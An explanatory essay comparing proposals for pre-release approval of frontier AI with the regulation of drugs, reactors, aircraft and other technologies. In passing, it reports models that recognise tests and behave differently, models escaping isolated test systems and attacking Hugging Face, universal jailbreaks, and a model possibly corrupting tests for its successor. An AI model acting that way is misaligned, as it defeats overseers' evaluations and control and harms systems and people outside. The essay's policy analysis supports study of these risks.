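In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for a federal regulator that developers would have to convince before releasing a model. He said that a drug company has to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to satisfy the FDA and that society should expect at least as much for AI, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. His figure is close to the estimate by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, but theirs includes failed drugs, and the safety work on one AI model could cost far less.

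The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, set out a fuller version in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that developers bear the burden of proof, that regulators examine models throughout development and before sale, and that industry fees fund the regulator. *Certified Safe* proposed two approvals for the largest projects, one before training and one before release.

In October, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argued for licensing on legal grounds. It reasoned that courts and insurers can compensate the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI companies warn about, so legal controls have to come beforehand. Congress already required a licence for every nuclear plant when it capped liability for reactor accidents in 1957.

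Other proposals borrow from nuclear power. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has urged AI companies to adopt the layers of backup used in reactors and aviation, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* describes him as calling for better engineering and planning rather than a licensing requirement. American reactor designers had a strong interest in avoiding accidents, but they also had a regulator who could refuse to let them build.

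*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at large banks and nuclear plants. The proposal would fix a weakness of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which is that the company wrote them for itself.

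Two bills in Congress would give officials some power over releases. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in Department of Energy tests before release, and would fine those that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the other, the Frontier Act, in July 2026. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The government would bear the burden of proof under the Frontier Act and would need good evidence of danger, even though the company would have most of the information.

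### Where the drug model fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea of approval before release with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a rule that a company can sell a product only after it has done a minimum set of experiments and a government agency is satisfied with the results. They doubt that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI, but think that better tests and experience with lighter regulation might make it workable.

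Much of the value of an approval rule comes from the experiments it leads companies to run. Drug companies pay for trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The 1976 chemicals law had no such rule, and most notices companies filed under it included no health or safety test results. An approval rule would give AI companies a reason to pay for research on testing, which they now do as they see fit. The rule would be much easier to write if AI models resembled drugs in a few important ways.

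The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, weighing its benefits against its risks for patients with a particular illness. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of uses, and the same model may write a school's timetable and advise someone about chest pain. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, concluded in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA-style review suits some parts of the AI industry better than others, and suits applications better than the base models they are built on. A tool for spotting sepsis, for instance, has a defined use, so a regulator can ask whether it works in hospitals.

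This is a good argument for reviewing medical and other high-stakes applications, but it does not address deliberate misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack will not submit their use of a model for review. A regulator could respond by limiting its approval of base models to a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving other uses to the agencies that already cover them. It would then not have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks across every possible use.

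Drug trials have an agreed endpoint, such as heart attacks, which researchers count in people who took the drug and people who did not. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell note that the uncertainty about AI is deeper than in most drug trials, since experts may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone give their odds. Misuse also adapts, unlike a drug's side effects, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard and then tell each other about it.

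Regulators could still choose a substitute, such as refusing approval until ten skilled attackers had each spent 50 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak. Under that rule, the first version of GPT-5.5 that AISI tested would have failed after six of the 500 hours, and OpenAI would have had to submit the repaired version for another test. The 500 hours are arbitrary, and passing would not prove the model safe. But NIH also had to choose its survival limit for weakened bacteria, and that limit gave Roy Curtiss a definite target.

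A drug is a more stable product than an AI model. Its chemical formula stays the same for decades, while OpenAI releases new models every few months. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 for a ten-month review like the FDA's, it would have received a decision in late April 2027. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had already released Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and published a system card for GPT-6.2. Developers also adjust a model's filters and instructions between releases, and these changes can matter as much as new training.

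Aviation regulators have partly solved this problem by approving changes to a certified aircraft without repeating the whole certification. That process failed with the 737 MAX, when key FAA officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made its new software. An AI regulator would need to test any update that made a model noticeably more capable or loosened its safeguards, and to check the developer's description of the changes.

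The FDA can track down a bad batch of pills, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Reviewing such a model before release is therefore more important, but the result is harder to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many people may work on an AI system between its first training and its final use, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. The original developer, the company that retrains the model and the business that connects it to a bank's computers could each create a danger that the others did not foresee.

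An American regulator would have limited control over foreign models. In July a Chinese company released Kimi K3, which was behind the best American models but close enough to alarm officials in Washington, and Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. thezvi called FDA-style control of American models the worst option unless China acted too. An American regulator could stop companies from hosting or selling an unapproved foreign model, which would affect most businesses, but it could not stop a determined criminal from downloading one. Approval would therefore work best while the most dangerous abilities exist only in a few models from companies the regulator can control, which may be a period of months.

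**A product that does not react to the test.** Unlike a drug such as thalidomide, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that Robinson also raised. More tests of the same kind would not solve this. An agency could study records of real use inside the company, where fewer cues suggest a test, and could check the model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognised a test. Researchers are still developing both methods. This mismatch has the weakest answer of the five because it casts doubt on the evidence that every other part of an approval system would use.

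### Danger before release

Approval before sale may also come too late. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), from AI Impacts, argues that product regulators usually check a finished product before people buy it. This works for a toaster, which cannot hurt the public in the factory, but an advanced AI system might do serious harm while its developer is still building or testing it.

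METR, which measures what AI models can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves could steal the weights of a model no customer has ever used, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes while running on the company's own computers. METR also worried that tests just before a launch leave evaluators little time and put them under pressure not to delay it. It wanted developers to test models earlier and to be more open about what they have built. The attack on Hugging Face by models still in testing happened eighteen months later.

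Defenders of product regulation can reply that many of the likely harms, such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime, depend on how many people can use a model. A check before release would help with those harms even if it did nothing to prevent laboratory accidents. Drug regulation also starts earlier than the AI Impacts argument implies, because a company needs permission, or at least no objection, from the FDA before it tests a drug in people.

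Nuclear licensing fits this problem better than drug approval does because it requires a first permit before construction. The approval before training in *Certified Safe* would serve the same purpose, but regulators would find it hard to know what to ask for at that stage. Reactor designers could calculate how much heat and radioactivity their fuel would produce. AI developers can predict roughly how much better a larger model will do on average, but they often learn about particular abilities only after training it.

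A regulator could require the developer to stop at several points during training, test the model, and show that its computers were secure enough before continuing. The early reactor licences suggest a risk, because companies had spent most of the money before the Atomic Energy Commission made its second decision. A developer that has spent billions on a training run will push just as hard to finish it. The regulator and the developer would therefore need to agree on the conditions for continuing before the run began.

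A few existing rules cover models that companies use internally. California requires large developers to give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such models. The state has no power to order a company to switch one off.

### The price of delay and the case for resilience

Ball's strongest objection to holding models back is that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. If that period lasts six months, the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited and public launches took up about 7 percent of it. A ten-month review would outlast it, and few investors would pay to train a model that was out of date before anyone could buy it. Based on these figures, developers could probably accept a short, predictable review, especially if it could begin while they were still finishing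 the model.

Ball also argues that developers learn how to make models safe mainly by watching large numbers of people use them. This is partly true, just as some rare side effects of drugs appear only after many people take them, but drug companies still have to run trials first. A monitored, staged release, like the one for GPT-5.6, provides some of the experience Ball wants at a lower risk. His worry that only governments and large companies would get the best models is harder to answer. A review lasting weeks would contribute little to this problem, but a permanent list of approved customers would contribute a lot.

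Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, doubt that controlling models is the right aim. A request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, and the harm depends on how someone uses the text. They would put most of the defences elsewhere, for example in email systems that catch fraudulent messages and in software that companies repair before attackers find the flaws, an approach they call resilience. They also warn that licensing would leave a few companies in charge of the most powerful models, so that one company's mistake could affect everybody.

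Resilience protects against foreign, stolen and open-weight models, which no American licence could cover. It works less well when defenders need much longer to act than attackers. A software company may repair a flaw in days, but hospitals can take months to install the repair, and developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous abilities to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. If the abilities spread faster than that, a delay before release is one of the few ways to give defenders more time.

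The two approaches can work together, as when Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. The June order's provision for giving trusted partners early access has the same purpose, but developers can ignore it. Congress could make early access compulsory without creating an FDA-style agency for AI. It would have to decide how long the head start should last, which organisations should get it, and what officials should do if defenders asked for more time.

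## Is the effort before AI's release unusual? A side-by-side comparison

A law requiring early access for defenders would make AI a little more like drugs and reactors, whose makers cannot skip the steps before release. The table below compares frontier AI with eleven earlier technologies. Its entries describe the United States unless they name another place, and "before" and "after" refer to the first serious harm. The figures for testing an airliner are rough estimates from *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials.

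| Technology | When the first safeguard came | Who can stop a release | Who must prove what | Built-in constraints | Monitoring after release | Cost and time before release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | After: the 1938 law followed 105 deaths | The FDA | The company, that the drug is safe and works | Few | Reports of side effects; patient registries for a few drugs | About eight years from the first human trial; $1.4 billion per approved drug, counting failures | Kept thalidomide out of pharmacies; missed the risk of Vioxx |
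| Power reactors | Before: reviews began in 1947, and a runaway reactor first killed people in 1961 | The NRC | The company, that the plant poses no undue risk | Containment buildings, backup cooling, automatic shutdown | Reports of faults | For NuScale, over $500 million and a review of three and a half years | A core half melted at Three Mile Island, but containment held |
| Airliners | After: the 1926 law followed years of fatal crashes | The FAA | The maker, that the design meets each rule | Backup systems | Flight recorders, incident reports, groundings | Several years of tests, costing hundreds of millions of dollars | Flying became far safer, but two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people |
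| Recombinant DNA | Before: scientists paused in 1974 | NIH, by cutting off grants | The researcher, that containment fits the estimated hazard | Weakened bacteria | Reports of accidents and staff illness | A delay of two or three years at most | No known injuries; the hazard may not have existed |
| Encrypted telephones | Before: the Clipper chip came in 1993, ahead of the crimes officials feared | Nobody at home; officials could refuse exports | Nobody | A spare key for the police | Wiretaps with a court order | Unknown | Few private buyers; the government gave up |
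| Colour copiers | Before: makers added hidden codes in the 1980s | Nobody, though some countries were uneasy about sales | Nobody | Banknote detectors, tracking dots | Police can trace a page to a machine | Unknown | Little evidence that counterfeiting fell |
| Gene drives | Before: biologists proposed limits in 2014 | Each country's government | The developer, that a release is safe enough | Drives designed to run out | Trapping mosquitoes after early trials | Twelve years so far, partly for technical reasons | No release yet |
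| Leaded petrol | After: sales paused only when workers had died | Some cities, but no federal agency | Critics, that it did harm | None | Research that the seller paid for | None before sale; a nine-month pause later | Decades of exposure to lead |
| Cars | After: the 1966 law followed over a million deaths | Nobody before sale | The maker declares that the car meets the standards | Seat belts and other safety equipment | Government tests and recalls | No wait for approval | Deaths per mile fell by three quarters, partly for other reasons |
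| Industrial chemicals | After: the law came in 1976 | The EPA, for new chemicals | The maker sends any test results it has, and the EPA judges the risk | None | Limited | 90 days, and often longer since 2016 | 62,000 older chemicals stayed on sale without review |
| Social media | After: the main EU law came in 2022 | Nobody before launch | In the EU, the largest platforms assess their own risks | Few | Company moderators | None at launch | Helped spread hatred in Myanmar; effects on teenagers disputed |
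| Frontier AI | Before the worst harms people fear: GPT-2 came out in stages in 2019 | Mainly the developer; also regulators in China and, after release, the EU | In the United States, nobody | Refusals and filters | Constant for hosted models, none for downloaded ones | Weeks or months; total spending undisclosed | Too early to judge |

In five of the eleven earlier cases, someone acted before the first serious harm. The cases are not a fair sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens for technology in general.

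The table is more useful for seeing which features go together. Congress did not give regulators the power to refuse a drug or an aircraft until people had died. Early safeguards for recombinant DNA and copiers relied mostly on cooperation. Reactors had both early rules and a strong authority, but their circumstances were unusual. The government owned every reactor before any company did, so no established industry could object when Congress required licences. AI's early safeguards resemble those for recombinant DNA, but a large industry already sells AI.

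### How early the safeguards came

Whether AI's safeguards came early depends on the harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages seven years before its models broke into Hugging Face, and developers now test for mass-casualty attacks that have not happened. For everyday harms, AI looks more like social media. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the technology was largely untested in real-world use and had already shown toxic effects on mental health.

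AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for past cases in which people prepared for a danger decades in advance. Rick Korzekwa looked for specific efforts to address severe and complex problems, made by people who had little support from other scientists, no experience of similar problems, and no way to tell whether their work was succeeding. He and his colleagues searched the internet, asked people they knew, and offered a reward for good leads.

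Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The number of years in advance and the lack of feedback counted for most of the total. No case clearly qualified, but six seemed worth more research, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Fleming's warning scored 7.11, the highest of the new cases. Clair Patterson's work on lead scored only 3.74 because he was fighting a harm that already existed.

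These scores are very rough. In more than half the cases, Korzekwa's high estimate exceeded his best guess for Leo Szilard, the physicist whose work he used as the standard. The search would also tend to miss successful efforts, since people seldom remember a disaster that somebody prevented thirty years in advance.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI was how much feedback people got. Even those who prepared for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. Korzekwa suggested that either feedback is common and AI developers will get it too, or AI is unusual. Since 2020, developers have learned a lot from jailbreaks and escaped agents, which favours the first explanation. But people could study and repair those failures afterwards, so they are a poorer guide to a failure that nobody can correct.

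Katja Grace had already studied two famous cases, neither chosen at random, in more depth for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. People sometimes cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success, and MIRI wanted to check whether this was true (MIRI, 2015). Szilard's case had a similar reputation. One of Grace's tests was whether people had begun to act at least fifteen years before they expected the danger.

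Asilomar failed that test. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the scientists, like AI developers, faced a fairly new and complicated risk that they could not safely learn about by trial and error. But the experiments that worried them were ready to start. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

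Most of what AI developers do before a release is no more far-sighted. Testers who attack a finished model look for harm it could do soon. Research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet is more far-sighted, but it is a small part of preparing any particular model for sale.

Grace also doubted that the Asilomar precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She gave the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, until better procedures halve the chance. This halves the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation. The same reasoning applies to AI if several companies each release a new model every few months.

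### What Szilard's foresight achieved

Szilard is the best example of long-range foresight. In 1934 he filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, before anyone had discovered fission and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. According to Grace's study, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), he asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. It refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936.

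Szilard's patent achieved little, neither hiding the idea nor interesting the military in it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) leaves open which of the two he wanted. It lists Grace's conclusions and includes a caution that nobody had separately vetted them.

Szilard's later campaign to stop physicists from publishing their results worked better for a while. It largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Grace concluded that this paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany's project, but there were also other reasons that project fell far behind the American one. By 1939 he and Albert Einstein were writing to President Roosevelt to suggest that the United States pursue atomic bombs itself.

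AI Impacts lists only four early actions that fit its criteria reasonably well. All four concern nuclear weapons. Three are Szilard's, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells. If the list is even roughly representative, people who worried about advanced AI decades ahead were doing something very rare. Safeguards introduced shortly before a product's release are much more common, and they make up most of the effort before an AI model's release.

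### How much effort goes into them

The physician's essay claims that drug companies spend 50 to 90 percent of their research and development money on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The AI figure comes from unnamed insiders. Better figures exist for all three industries, though they measure different things.

| | New drugs | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
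| Money | Human trials take nearly 70% of the $1.4 billion spent per approved drug | NuScale spent over $500 million on information for one application | Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety work in one week |
| Staff | No comparable figure | About 1,000 people working for a year on NuScale's application | Safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, by Olson's rough estimate |
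| Time | About eight years from the first human trial to approval | About three and a half years to review NuScale's design | About a month of access for US officials before GPT-5.6's limited launch |

Anthropic's 6 percent estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing went to safety monitoring. The upper figure may be a mistake, since EconoTimes gives 12 percent as the share for research that AI was driving. Anthropic made the estimate itself, and a share of computing power leaves out salaries and outside testers.

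Olson's estimate is just as loose, but it gives some sense of scale. If the flight carried 300 people, they would have to work for more than three years to match the hours spent on NuScale's application, though not all of those hours went to safety.

Drug figures have a similar problem, because most trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is dangerous. The essay gives average costs of $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2 and $20 million for phase 3. It also gives the average number of trials in each phase, so the total before approval, in millions of dollars, is:

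*1.7 × 4 + 2.0 × 13 + 2.8 × 20 = 88.8*

This total is far below DiMasi and his colleagues' estimate, mainly because it leaves out failed drugs. Phase 1, which mainly tests what dose people can tolerate, accounts for less than $7 million of the total, or 8 percent. The later phases also reveal side effects, but they need many patients largely to show that the drug works. Safety's share of this trial spending could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent, depending on how one counts phases 2 and 3. AI companies also test whether their models are useful, but don't usually call that safety work.

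The percentages also depend on the denominator. A training run makes the product, while a drug trial tests one that already exists and is often cheap to make, so AI's safety share would look small even if developers tested as thoroughly as drug companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at three developers, including OpenAI. If a company spends $30 million testing a model, $100 million on its final training run and $1 billion on all its research, the testing costs 30 percent as much as the run but only 3 percent as much as the research.

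A small percentage can still be a lot of money. If a company spent $5 billion a year on research computing, 6 percent would be $300 million. That is several times what one drug's trials cost, according to the essay's figures, although the company would spread it over all its models and longer-term research.

The essay also estimates the cost of drug-style evidence. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded teams could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no success. At $1 million each, these would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a drug trial of similar size.

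Amateurs are easier to imitate. According to the essay, an online game in which people try to trick an AI system has drawn more than a million sessions. But attackers share their methods, so once one team has found a jailbreak, the success rate of teams working separately is no longer a good measure of the danger.

Governments spend little on checking the developers' work. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded agency of its kind, has only about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

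AI developers spend much less time, and probably much less labour, on safety work before release than companies that need a licence. They do far more than GM did before it sold leaded petrol, or than Facebook did before it opened to students. We can't conclude much more from the available figures, and larger claims about AI's safety budget usually depend on comparing unlike things.

### Who could say no

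The FDA, the NRC and the FAA can each refuse to approve a product. NIH had less legal power over recombinant DNA research, but most biologists needed its grants. No single funder has similar power over AI companies, whose investors generally want them to release their products.

In the United States, the developer usually decides whether to release a model, although officials delayed two models in June 2026. Competitors have sometimes helped with testing, but they cannot stop a rival's launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models before release, but also that their leaders were openly feuding.

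Outside groups can also grade the developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, gave Anthropic the best overall grade in its summer 2026 index, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed but could still release models.

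The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points out that Europe leads in AI safety regulation, yet its top AI company, Mistral, came last. This result is weak evidence against regulation, because the index appeared in July, before the European Commission could enforce its rules on these models. A later index will be a fairer test of whether regulation helps.

### RAND's comparison

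Vermeer, in his report for RAND, asked which older system of control would suit AI. He chose four technologies, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them. He also wanted cases that differed from one another. His main criteria were these:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
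| Serious risks to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering is the most doubtful entry. Vermeer notes that it describes policy at the time of Asilomar, and he treats biological weapons separately, as the Asilomar organisers did.

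He concluded that no single precedent fits all of AI. If a kind of AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps with an international agency. If the risks are small, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If the technology is dangerous but cheap to develop, he preferred the shared professional rules of genetic engineering to the export controls that failed for encryption.

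Frontier models currently fit the nuclear case best because they require huge numbers of specialised chips, but they may not fit it for long. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A dangerous ability could therefore move from Vermeer's first category toward his last in less time than the NRC takes to review a reactor.

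Shared rules can also fail when nobody has the power to stop a determined person. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, despite Chinese regulations and public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers knew about his work but did not stop him. He went to prison for three years, but only after the children were born.

Vermeer also argued that a pause in AI research would fail unless people agreed on the risks, noting that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause had ignored it. He thought a serious incident might change this. The Hugging Face attack and the calls for restraint that followed in autumn 2026 suggest he was partly right, although the companies still disagree about how far to slow down.

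### Three readings of the record

Some AI companies test for disasters that have not happened and sometimes give up sales as a result, which supports the view that their foresight is exceptional. Berg's group and the gene-drive biologists also acted early, but they were mostly academics with no product on the market. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though both faced strong competition. It is hard to find a car maker or social media company that did anything similar before a law or a scandal forced it to. But the AI companies also decide which dangers count and when to change their promises, which weakens the case for exceptional foresight. According to the Future of Life Institute, the largest ones had weakened important commitments by July 2026 as their models grew more powerful.

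On the opposite reading, AI is under exceptionally little binding control. The best evidence for this comes from AI developers' own warnings. In the government's 1957 reactor study, the worst accident would have killed 3,400 people, and Congress required a licence for every plant. Some AI developers warn of something far worse, yet no American law requires them to ask permission. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race between companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

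This argument is strong if the warnings are roughly right. Chemicals and social media faced even weaker rules at first, so AI's lack of regulation is unusual mainly relative to the danger its makers describe. The argument is also compatible with the claim of foresight, because a company can start safety work early without being accountable to anyone outside it.

AI only partly follows the usual pattern, in which strict rules come after accidents. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after the elixir deaths, and OpenAI similarly rebuilt its isolated test systems after its models had escaped from them. But China's filing rule, the EU's AI Act and California's law all took effect before the attack on Hugging Face. The executive order of June 2026 was a response to what Mythos could do, not to any deaths.

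The sceptic has a better argument about regulators' power to refuse a release. Outside China, the early AI rules mostly require companies to test, report and disclose. American drug and aviation regulators got their stronger powers only after deaths that the public could not ignore. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody. The historical pattern has been most consistent on this point, and AI will break it if Congress gives an agency a veto before any such disaster.

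### What has few precedents

Companies rarely tell the public that a product they are selling might cause a catastrophe. GM reassured people about lead, and Merck defended Vioxx. AI companies' leaders and staff, however, have often given such warnings. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) quotes David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, as saying that he resigned because companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

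The warnings may also be good for business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of these views were sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Strict rules on Chinese open-weight models would protect their sales. Similarly, aircraft makers in 1926 wanted federal certificates partly to drive out careless competitors, and the certificates were still a good idea. A company can propose a sound rule that serves its own interests, but someone else should check who would benefit from the details.

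Developers of hosted AI can also monitor individual use unusually closely. They can check every request as it arrives and refuse to answer. A drug company does not know when a patient takes a pill, and even the thalidomide registry recorded only who received the drug. Social media companies also track each user, but mainly to choose posts and sell advertising.

This gives AI developers a safeguard that almost no earlier manufacturer had, but it considerably reduces users' privacy. Few private buyers wanted a Clipper telephone, even though the police needed a court order to tap it. Many people now tell a chatbot about their health or marriage, although the company can inspect what they write. Users who object can download an open-weight model instead, but people who want to hide dangerous activity can do the same.

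Finally, AI models increasingly help build their own successors. Scripps News reports that Claude plays some part in 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development, and that about 30,000 AI agents are running at the company at any time. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company wants to track how much of this work AI does and how well people oversee it, and plans to let outside evaluators verify the numbers. Boeing's employees checked their own company's aircraft, but the aircraft themselves had no role in designing or inspecting later ones. If a model with an undetected fault helps write the tests for its successor, the new model could inherit the fault and the tests could miss it.
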